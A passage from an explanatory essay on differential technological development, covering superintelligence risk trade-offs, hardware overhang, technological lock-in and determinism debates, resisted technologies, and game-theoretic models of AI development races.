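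McAleese also quantified the trade-off, guessing that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change together add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, so if these were the only other risks, people could wait for centuries to build it. Other new technologies add much more. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese put their combined risk this century at about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI.

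Spread evenly over the century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 points a year, far less than the one point McAleese expects from a year of safety research. Waiting therefore looks better than rushing to put superintelligence first. But this result depends almost entirely on his guess about safety research, which assumes about fifty years of steady progress. If a year of research gained only a tenth as much, the two figures would be nearly equal. McAleese prefers a third option, in which governments slow all the risky technologies together. This would give safety researchers more time without letting nanotechnology overtake AI. He admits that the necessary cooperation might be hard to achieve.

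Other people think the dangers besides AI are larger than these estimates suggest. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises an argument by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly every star from producing one. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is probably a catastrophe. It is unlikely to be a superintelligence that destroys its makers, since such a machine would probably spread through space itself, and astronomers would see it. Amodei concluded that dangers arising before AI, including unknown ones, deserve more weight. In the formula above, that means a larger n and a stronger case for developing superintelligence first. The argument is shaky, though, because the obstacle may lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life, and, as one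 reader of the post objected, a machine could destroy its makers without spreading through space.

### Hardware before software

Order also matters within AI, where a software breakthrough is likely to be more abrupt if computer hardware has already advanced beyond what the software needs. If, for example, a program as capable as a human researcher needs one large computer to run, programmers who finish it when the world has ten such computers can run ten copies. With ten thousand computers, they can run ten thousand copies within days, and those copies can start improving the program. Writers on AI call this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

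This is one reason Bostrom was wary of faster hardware progress. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises his case, better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It also lets small projects compete, and he expected these to care less about safety. An abrupt jump leaves people less time to respond, but it also makes it more likely that one project gets far enough ahead to prevent competition among many, which Bostrom counted partly as a benefit. On balance, he thought faster hardware was probably bad from the impersonal perspective.

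Bostrom accepted that better hardware had brought benefits such as the internet, but suspected that people already had enough hardware for most of the uses that help them communicate and deliberate. Amodei replied that someone in the 1960s could have thought the same and would have been wrong. This is a good objection to Bostrom's guess about the benefits, but it does not address his worry about abruptness.

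There are two ways to keep hardware from running ahead of software. One is to slow hardware down, which McAleese leaned towards because the first developers able to build a superintelligence would then reach that point later, and would be few, visible and rich enough to pay for safety teams. The other is to bring software forward, so that less room for sudden improvement remains by the time AI systems can do the improving themselves. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest this in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Bringing software forward would make the fastest period of change slower, but that period would start earlier.

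Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out a related argument from Bostrom's book. People will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that starts earlier has weaker technology to work with, so it takes longer to succeed and gives people more time to prepare. On this argument, a danger that seemed to be a reason for delay is actually a reason to start earlier.

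The argument ignores how an early start changes when superintelligence arrives. Suppose an effort begun in year 0 takes fifteen years, while one begun in year 10 takes ten. Starting early gives people five more years of serious preparation, but superintelligence arrives in year 15 instead of year 20. This is worthwhile only if those extra years of preparation are worth more than the five quieter years people lose. The argument also fails if people can prepare without a large project frightening them into it.

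### Brain emulation before AI

In 2014 Bostrom seriously considered brain emulation as another route to machine intelligence. Researchers would scan a human brain in great detail and run a copy of it on a computer. Would people be safer if emulations came before other forms of advanced AI?

He considered three possible advantages of emulation and doubted each. People might be able to predict what an emulation would do because they understand how humans behave, but that would be much harder once somebody had modified it. Emulations might inherit human values, but those are often unpleasant, and a copy good enough for paid work may not be good enough to preserve the person's kindness. Emulation might also lead to a slower transition, which would be easier to control but would give more rival groups time to catch up. *Superintelligence 27* questions whether the transition would be slower at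 all.

The larger difficulty is that somebody would probably still build AI after emulation, so humanity would have to get through two transitions. The formula for nanotechnology applies here too. If the direct route to AI carries a 20 per cent risk and emulation carries 5 per cent, developing emulation first is better only if it lowers the later risk from AI to below about 16 per cent. Bostrom gave some reasons why it might. The emulations could help to control the new AI, and because they would already be fast and numerous, AI would be a smaller jump. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. He thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he could not say whether it would reduce the total risk from both transitions.

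Trying to develop emulation sooner could also produce brain-inspired AI first, because scientists could build it after learning only part of how the brain works. Bostrom expected that to be the worst of the three routes. If moral rules keep careful researchers from experimenting on emulated people, less scrupulous teams may take the lead, or emulations may become very powerful before anyone has properly tested their goals.

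### A century of inventions in a decade

The arguments about nanotechnology and emulation each compare a pair of inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what happens when AI does the research behind nearly all inventions. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They calculated that if the trends of early 2025 continued, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year once it matched the human total, with a 2.5-fold increase from more hardware multiplied by a tenfold increase from greater efficiency. To make a century of progress in a decade, total research effort would need to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or perhaps 10,000-fold if experiments and equipment hold researchers back. AI research effort grows ten-million-fold even in their conservative scenario, and they thought a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not.

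AI would speed up some fields more than others, so it could change the order in which technologies arrive. They expect the greatest gains in fields where researchers can make much of their progress through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, would gain less. Suppose that a defence would take ten years, with seven for research and three for trials and installation, and that a weapon would take fifteen years, all for research. If AI makes research ten times faster but cannot shorten trials or installation, the defence arrives after 3.7 years and the weapon after 1.5. The weapon now arrives about two years before the defence instead of five years after it, even though nobody chose to favour the weapon.

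Laws and institutions are slower still. Forethought compares the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. This is why the yearly risk in the first example may not stay at 2 per cent when the schedule is shortened. AI advisers might help, but elected officials would still have to understand the advice, and elections and treaty talks would take time.

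If superintelligence comes early in the sequence, people can leave some later problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to arrive late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, though they would like a few people to study it. In 2003, by contrast, Bostrom feared that nanotechnology might come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about problems that arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a politician or company director might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and then control the superintelligence that was supposed to protect everyone else.

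Some solutions also have to come before the technology. Two countries that don't know which of them will build superintelligence first might both agree to share its benefits, since a guaranteed 20 per cent of an enormous gain may be worth more to them than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one of them has built it, that country has little reason to agree to share. Rules that countries agree on early can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

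### Early choices that last

Technologies can last in the same way through lock-in, where an early choice persists because switching has become too expensive or difficult. The economist Brian Arthur explained how this can happen with a model of increasing returns, in which a product becomes more attractive as more people use it.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. At the start, red's expected final share is one half. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and red's expected final share rises to two thirds, because later draws leave red's share unchanged on average. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which makes red's share 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which makes it 2/4. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3, and the same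 calculation works for every later draw.

Two thirds is an average over many urns where the first draw was red. Each urn settles on its own share, and red ends up with the majority in three quarters of them. Later draws matter much less. If an urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, one more red draw raises red's expected share only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent.

Neither colour takes over completely in this urn, but one comes to dominate when returns are stronger. Suppose you instead draw three balls each time, putting each back before drawing the next, and then add a ball of whichever colour came up most. When two thirds of the balls are red, you add a red one 74 per cent of the time, so red's share tends to grow. In the long run almost all the balls are the same colour, and the early draws largely determine which.

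In a 1989 paper, Arthur replaced the balls with buyers choosing between two competing standards. Suppose half the buyers prefer design A by five points, half prefer design B by five points, and every earlier sale of a design adds one point to its value. Buyers arrive in random order. While sales are close, everyone buys their favourite. But once A leads by more than five sales, even people who prefer B buy A, and nobody buys B again. In their summary of the model in *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) write that this can happen even when the winner is intrinsically worse.

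Falling costs can have a similar effect. With many technologies, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Most of the studies that Way and colleagues cite put the fall between 5 and 40 per cent. Suppose two designs both start at a cost of 100. The older one gets 10 per cent cheaper with each doubling and has already been through ten of them, so it costs 35. The newer one would get 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling, but it still costs 100. After five doublings it would cost 33 and beat the older design, but no buyer wants to pay for the expensive units that must be made first. Way and colleagues show that the best choice can depend on the size of the future market. The newer design should get most of the investment if demand is above a critical level, and little if it is below. This kind of lock-in doesn't happen where costs don't fall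 with experience, as with most minerals and fossil fuels.

Nuclear power may be a real case in which the order of arrival changed the outcome. Robin Cowan describes it in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). In the early 1950s nobody knew which kind of reactor would make the cheapest electricity. Canadian engineers worked on reactors that use heavy water, while the British and French built gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores. The US Navy needed a reactor compact enough for a submarine and chose one cooled by ordinary water, known as light water, for the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954. The same programme led to the first large civilian plant in the United States, which opened at Shippingport in 1957. American manufacturers then sold light-water plants at a loss to win customers, and the US government promoted them in Europe. By the end of the 1960s even France had given up its own design, and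 most of the world's nuclear plants today are light-water reactors.

Cowan thought that one of the other designs might have served power companies better, but there is no way to test this. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors were badly delayed and over budget, which suggests that light water was a reasonable choice. But the British built only a few of them, so inexperience may explain some of the trouble. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors, so the lock-in was never complete. The case does show that a military need unrelated to cheap electricity gave one design a long head start.

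Even a wise planner might not have avoided the problem. Way and colleagues describe a later model by Cowan in which a planner tries one of two technologies at a time and learns from the results. The best strategy still eventually settles on one of them, and if the better technology happens to perform badly in its early trials, the planner may abandon it for good.

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous and most disputed example of lock-in. The economic historian Paul David described it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, the inventors of the typewriter arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the metal bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, so offices bought machines that had it, so more typists learned it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but almost nobody switched to it, even though its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining within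 about ten days of work in US Navy experiments that David cited.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that Dvorak's layout was never much better. They found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments and evidence that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists, and later studies found that the layout had an advantage of only a few per cent. They also argued that if people would gain more from a better product than it costs them to switch, somebody can make money by arranging the switch, for example by selling the product cheaply at first. Costly mistakes of this kind should therefore be rare.

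On typing speed, Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence. A keyboard layout from the 1870s is still in use, but keeping it seems to have slowed typists very little. Liebowitz and Margolis's general point is weaker where the harm falls on people who are not customers. A DNA printer without screening works well for the laboratory that owns it. Screening would mostly protect people with no connection to that laboratory, and no manufacturer can easily charge them for replacing the machine.

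## Whether the order can be changed

A better order is useful only if somebody can bring it about. Technological determinists doubt that anyone can, and they have a good deal of evidence, starting with the fact that inventions need precursors. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, and it is hard to imagine nuclear power stations coming before coal-fired ones.

### Several inventors at once

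Once the precursors exist, more than one person often arrives at the same invention. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. At least six men claimed to have thought of the electric railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether electric railways were not inevitable once people had railways and electric motors (quoted in Kelly, 2010). In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who did not know of each other, found the same way to smelt aluminium.

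Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like this show that independent discovery is possible, but not how common it is. He tentatively estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of being reinvented within a decade. Important inventions seem to have multiple inventors more often. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 had more than one inventor who at least described a workable idea. In 72 cases, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Potter suspects that his figures are higher because important problems attract more people.

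His figures are good evidence that most major inventions would have been made without their inventor. They are weaker evidence of when, because some of the efforts he counts were decades apart. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, and Bell Labs filed its own patent in 1948. Lilienfeld probably could not have built a working transistor with the materials of his day. Without the Bell Labs team, somebody else would very likely have made one, but nobody can say whether it would have taken one more year or ten.

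### Competition as the driving force

Determinists also have to explain why people adopt inventions that many of them dislike. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, offered an explanation in 2015 that he called military–economic adaptationism. He described it again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, when he was working on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He argues that a community can choose tools that suit its beliefs, but it needs resources to survive and may have to defend itself. If one group uses a new technology to become richer or stronger, its neighbours have to adopt the technology too or risk losing their resources to that group.

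Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. Within about fifteen years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan could refuse guns only as long as stronger countries left it alone, and the sea had helped keep those countries away.

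The mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a real advantage over people who go without it, and if rivals are close enough, and hostile or competitive enough, to use that advantage. It can also take a long time. Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened in the modern era, though fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments. The mechanism can work without a war, because governments can imagine what a stronger rival might do to them.

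Competition also does much less to speed up technologies that protect other people. Dafoe's example is the seat belt. Engineers could in principle have invented it before the car, since it doesn't depend on the engine, but drivers waited decades for it. He considers differential technological development very important and compares AI safety research to trying to invent the seat belt before the car.

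But he also gives reasons to doubt that people can do this often. Someone who wants to change the order has to find two workable paths that others are not already taking, and predict where each leads. Just knowing which invention will work next is valuable enough to build a business on, so such knowledge is presumably rare. This objection is stronger for profitable inventions than for protective ones. Entrepreneurs have little reason to look for a safety device if the people it protects will not pay for it, so good ideas may go unused for longer.

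### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, have made the most sweeping recent statement of determinism. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

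They apply this to the choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. A better vacuum cleaner still needs somebody to push it, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that companies and countries that automate fully will outcompete the rest, so somebody will build AI that replaces workers. In their view, the only choice left is whether to speed up the change or wait for others to make it.

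Most of the restrictions in their history failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for officials, but the effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They consider nuclear power a poor test because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for a similar price. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute.

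Their case also rests on societies that developed separately. Kevin Kelly observed in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving technology follows a fixed course would require running history again and getting the same result. Isolated societies are the nearest available substitute. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation with irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, although its people had been separated from his own for more than 10,000 years.

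Separate civilisations resembled each other much more closely in which technologies they developed than in the order they developed them. Barnett and his co-founders include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations invented independently. People in ancient Mexico made wheeled toys, but they apparently never used wheels for serious transport, perhaps because they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. They built great cities without carts, which people in Europe and Asia had used for thousands of years.

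Despite their title, Barnett and colleagues also accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They deny only that people can forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. They also urge readers to speed up automation, partly because it could bring medical cures sooner, and this advice would be pointless if nobody could change when a technology arrives. If people can change the date of one technology without changing the dates of the others by the same amount, they can change the order. The failed bans don't show otherwise, because none of them was an attempt to develop a defence sooner.

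Critics replied within weeks. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejected total determinism and argued that differential development is achievable. Kulveit objected that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when a civilisation that learned to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. That is a fair objection to the word "inevitable", but it depends on a kind of coordination that people have not yet achieved.

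### Inventions that came late

Some inventions seem to have come centuries after they became possible. People in China were apparently flying paper lanterns lifted by hot air before AD 200, but nobody seems to have gone up in a hot-air balloon until 1783. A balloon big enough to carry a person needs a lot of light, tightly woven cloth, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all sixteen centuries.

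Crawford (2022) suggests a test for such cases. An invention's lateness needs explaining only if a long time passes after it is technically possible and somebody wants to buy it. Wheeled luggage appeared in 1970, thousands of years after wheels and bags, but Quartz's *20 inventions that should have existed centuries earlier* points out that porters used to carry travellers' bags. On Crawford's test, the delay should be counted only from when travellers began to carry their own, which makes it much shorter.

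Anaesthesia mattered far more. Quartz notes that people had known for millennia that some plants dull pain, yet surgeons went on operating on conscious patients because they thought of pain as part of surgery. It is less clear that anyone could have given safe, reliable doses of those plants, so the delay may be shorter than it looks.

In both cases, as with DNA screening, the people who could have solved the problem did not suffer from it themselves. Travellers with porters didn't have to carry their own bags, and surgeons didn't feel the pain of the operation. Late inventions are therefore some evidence that people could develop neglected protections years sooner, but little evidence about whether anyone can hold back a technology that powerful groups want.

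### Technologies that people held back

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of these cases, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* sets out the lessons.

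The first is nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance in the United States to 1964, when opponents blocked a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and in 2011 Germany decided to close its plants. Such restraint has cost some countries billions of dollars a year, and thousands of people have died who would have lived with cleaner air. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

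Some countries have refused nuclear power for decades, but France kept building plants, so the refusals delayed nuclear power worldwide but didn't stop it. They may also have changed the order in which energy sources became cheap. Until about 1970, nuclear plants followed the usual pattern of getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity. Then countries built fewer plants, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, while wind and solar power kept getting cheaper. With less opposition, cheap nuclear power might have come before cheap solar power. Nielsen adds that opponents seem to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without ever banning them, by making them too expensive to develop.

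Geoengineering would cool the planet deliberately, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. According to AI Impacts, it could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Scientists proposed it in 1974, but research was largely taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold. Small advocacy groups have still stopped outdoor experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the method to be safe, although it is hard to show this without experiments.

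Geoengineering research was delayed for about thirty years, and one respected scientist did much to end the delay. The delay doesn't show that governments would keep refusing to use geoengineering, because warming has not yet become harmful enough to tempt them strongly. Whether the delay improved the order of development depends on whether geoengineering protects against warming or is a danger in its own right, and experts disagree about that.

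The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. A US law of 1974 created ethics boards to review medical research, and challenge trials have been rare, with at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first one for a covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. So people delayed the method but didn't reject it permanently, and the delay probably held back a protective technology.

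None of the three is an example of the whole world permanently giving up a technology. Human cloning comes closer, and Barnett and his co-founders call it an apparent counterexample. But they note that it has been feasible for only about a generation, and a country would need many decades to gain much from it.

It is also unclear how strong the temptation was. Nuclear power and faster vaccines would have benefited millions of people, but the company or official making the decision would have received only a small part of that benefit. AI Impacts considers this the biggest weakness in its evidence. Regulators have even less to gain, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Opponents who succeed in slowing a technology may not get the result they want. Chernobyl was a good argument for better-designed reactors, but much of the public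 concluded that there should be no reactors at all.

### Whether and when

Determinists often address whether a technology will ever exist, while their critics address whether its date can move by a few years. The multiple inventors, the smuggled machines and the fate of Tokugawa Japan all suggest that a powerful technology will arrive eventually, as Bostrom's completion conjecture also implies. But the same history includes delays of five, thirty and two hundred years.

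A short delay can be enough to reverse an order. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and kept covid from spreading widely until early 2022, after most adults had received a vaccine. The virus eventually spread there anyway, but most New Zealanders were first exposed to it after the vaccine, whereas people in Italy and New York had been exposed before. The delay was under two years, and it worked because researchers elsewhere used the time to develop a vaccine.

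How long a new technology can be delayed depends on how long only a few groups are able to build it. Dafoe describes a limited period in which a breakthrough in AI is likely to happen. Researchers had some of the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were fast enough to make them useful, so the ideas could not have had their effect much earlier. They were also unlikely to wait much longer, because once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can try them. Barnett and his co-founders estimate that enough computing power for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022, so even in their own example, it came about two years after it first became possible.

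### What makes steering easier

It is easier to change when a technology arrives if only a few people or companies can produce it. Climate scientists could keep geoengineering off the agenda because there were few of them and they cared what their colleagues thought. Dependence on a single supplier can have a similar effect. The Dutch company ASML is almost the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and people in the industry told Nielsen that its advantage is surprisingly hard to replicate. He thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. The US government has used ASML's position to slow China's access to these machines by pressing the company to limit its sales there.

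Visible work is easier to regulate than hidden work. Inspectors soon notice if somebody starts to build a nuclear plant, but the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in secret. Expensive inputs also make regulation easier, because fewer groups can afford them and other people can track who buys them. Bostrom made this point in 2002, when he was pessimistic only about bans on technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Encryption software was close to the hardest case to regulate, because anybody could copy it for free.

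In late 2026, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is easier to steer than encryption was but harder than nuclear power. Only a few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can build the strongest models, and they need enormous data centres full of advanced chips. A government that wanted to delay the next generation could start with those companies and their data centres. It would have less success restricting systems that already exist. The best Chinese models are only some months behind, and their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run them.

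Outsiders can see only part of AI development. They can see a data centre, but AI Impacts warned that one training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they release, so outsiders cannot judge the state of the art from what is on sale.

Limits on sales would probably slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power. Nuclear engineers learn from plants that customers have paid for. But AI companies already use their own models to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research, so they could keep improving a system that no customer is allowed to use. They also expect to keep much of the value they create, which makes the temptation to develop AI stronger than the temptation in any of Heninger's three cases. A research taboo like the one on geoengineering would come too late, because thousands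 of people have already built careers in AI.

Rules on AI may also have to meet a higher standard than rules on nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so rules that prevent most plants from being built prevent most of the waste. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that stopped nine developers out of ten would only postpone the danger until the tenth finished. How much the delay helped would depend on what everyone else, including the other nine developers, had prepared by then.

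## Why competing groups take risks that all would rather avoid

Suppose five companies are racing to sell the first cheap DNA printer, and any of them can launch sooner by leaving out the screening software. Doing so raises a company's expected profit by 10 million dollars, all of it taken from its rivals, and adds 20 million dollars to the expected damage from misuse. If the five companies share the damage equally, each gains 10 million by skipping screening and bears only 4 million of the damage it adds, so all five skip it. Their gains then cancel out, and each bears 4 million for each of the five unscreened printers, or 20 million in total, which leaves them all worse off than if they had all kept the software.

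Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. In a race, the winner keeps most of the prize while everyone shares the harm, so each competitor takes more risk than the group as a whole would choose. The example also understates the externality, because most of the damage from a real epidemic would fall on people outside the printer companies.

Economists studied races long before they worried about AI. In 1979 Glenn Loury modelled how the number of competing firms affects their research, and in 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed why a firm may adopt a new technology early to get ahead of a rival. Haste could waste money in those models, while in models of AI races it can also endanger people.

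### The basic racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the danger depends only on the winner's caution.

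A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, neither knowing its own or its rival's skill, both choose complete safety (s = 1), each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its caution to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60 per cent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to lower its caution. They stop at s = 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 by one team would lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of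 disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had chosen complete safety.

The same reasoning works for n teams. A team that lowers its caution by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

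(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, and therefore s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Teams become less cautious when they face more rivals or are more hostile to one another. Wide differences in skill make them more cautious, because cutting corners then seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors then varied what the teams know. If each team knows only its own skill, a skilled team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while an unskilled one takes more risk. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the result depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. Suppose the leader chooses caution s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that much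 caution. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's caution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give in a few cases:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
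| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When e = 0.5, μ = 5 and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because the most skilled of five teams is unlikely to have skill so low that it would take the risk.

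The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that teams choose their level of caution only once, that they know exactly how dangerous each choice is, and that the team with the highest score always wins.

### Adding luck and more companies

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their version, a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning more when the race is more decisive. A state whose performance is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10, and almost always if it is 100. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to cut corners if luck will probably settle the result.

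Luck also changes how information affects risk. States that learn their rivals are far ahead or behind relax, while those that learn they are nearly level take more risks. In one example with high hostility, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Armstrong's warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead would settle, and it is hard to say whether AI is one of them.

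Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first satellites to illustrate the danger of close races. The US government gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, and a test launch failed in December before another launch succeeded in January. The case is weak evidence that close races are often dangerous, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it to fit their model and nobody has measured how decisive that race was.

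They also considered races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. If both states' tests matter equally and hostility is at its maximum, states that know neither their own skill nor their rival's take half as much care as they would if only the winner's tests mattered. This is because each state's care now removes only half of the danger. Such a race is probably closer to AI development, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

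A long lead doesn't always make a race safer either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, a follower that is moderately hostile or not very capable won't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile follower may deploy it while still behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile states but raises it between very hostile ones.

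Companies, unlike states, compete for the same chips and researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms divide the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a threshold number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if anyone achieves AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Below the threshold, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer, because firms put some of the extra into safety.

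Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, worked out how much of the pressure comes from each source. Imagine asking a company to accept one more month of delay. It agrees only if the month removes enough danger from the industry as a whole. The reduction it demands is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the companies' total potential earnings. With three companies, Gan's figures give about 8.3 per cent a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If one rule bound all three companies, none could improve its odds of winning the prize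 by moving faster, and they would accept a month's delay for a 0.25 per cent reduction in danger.

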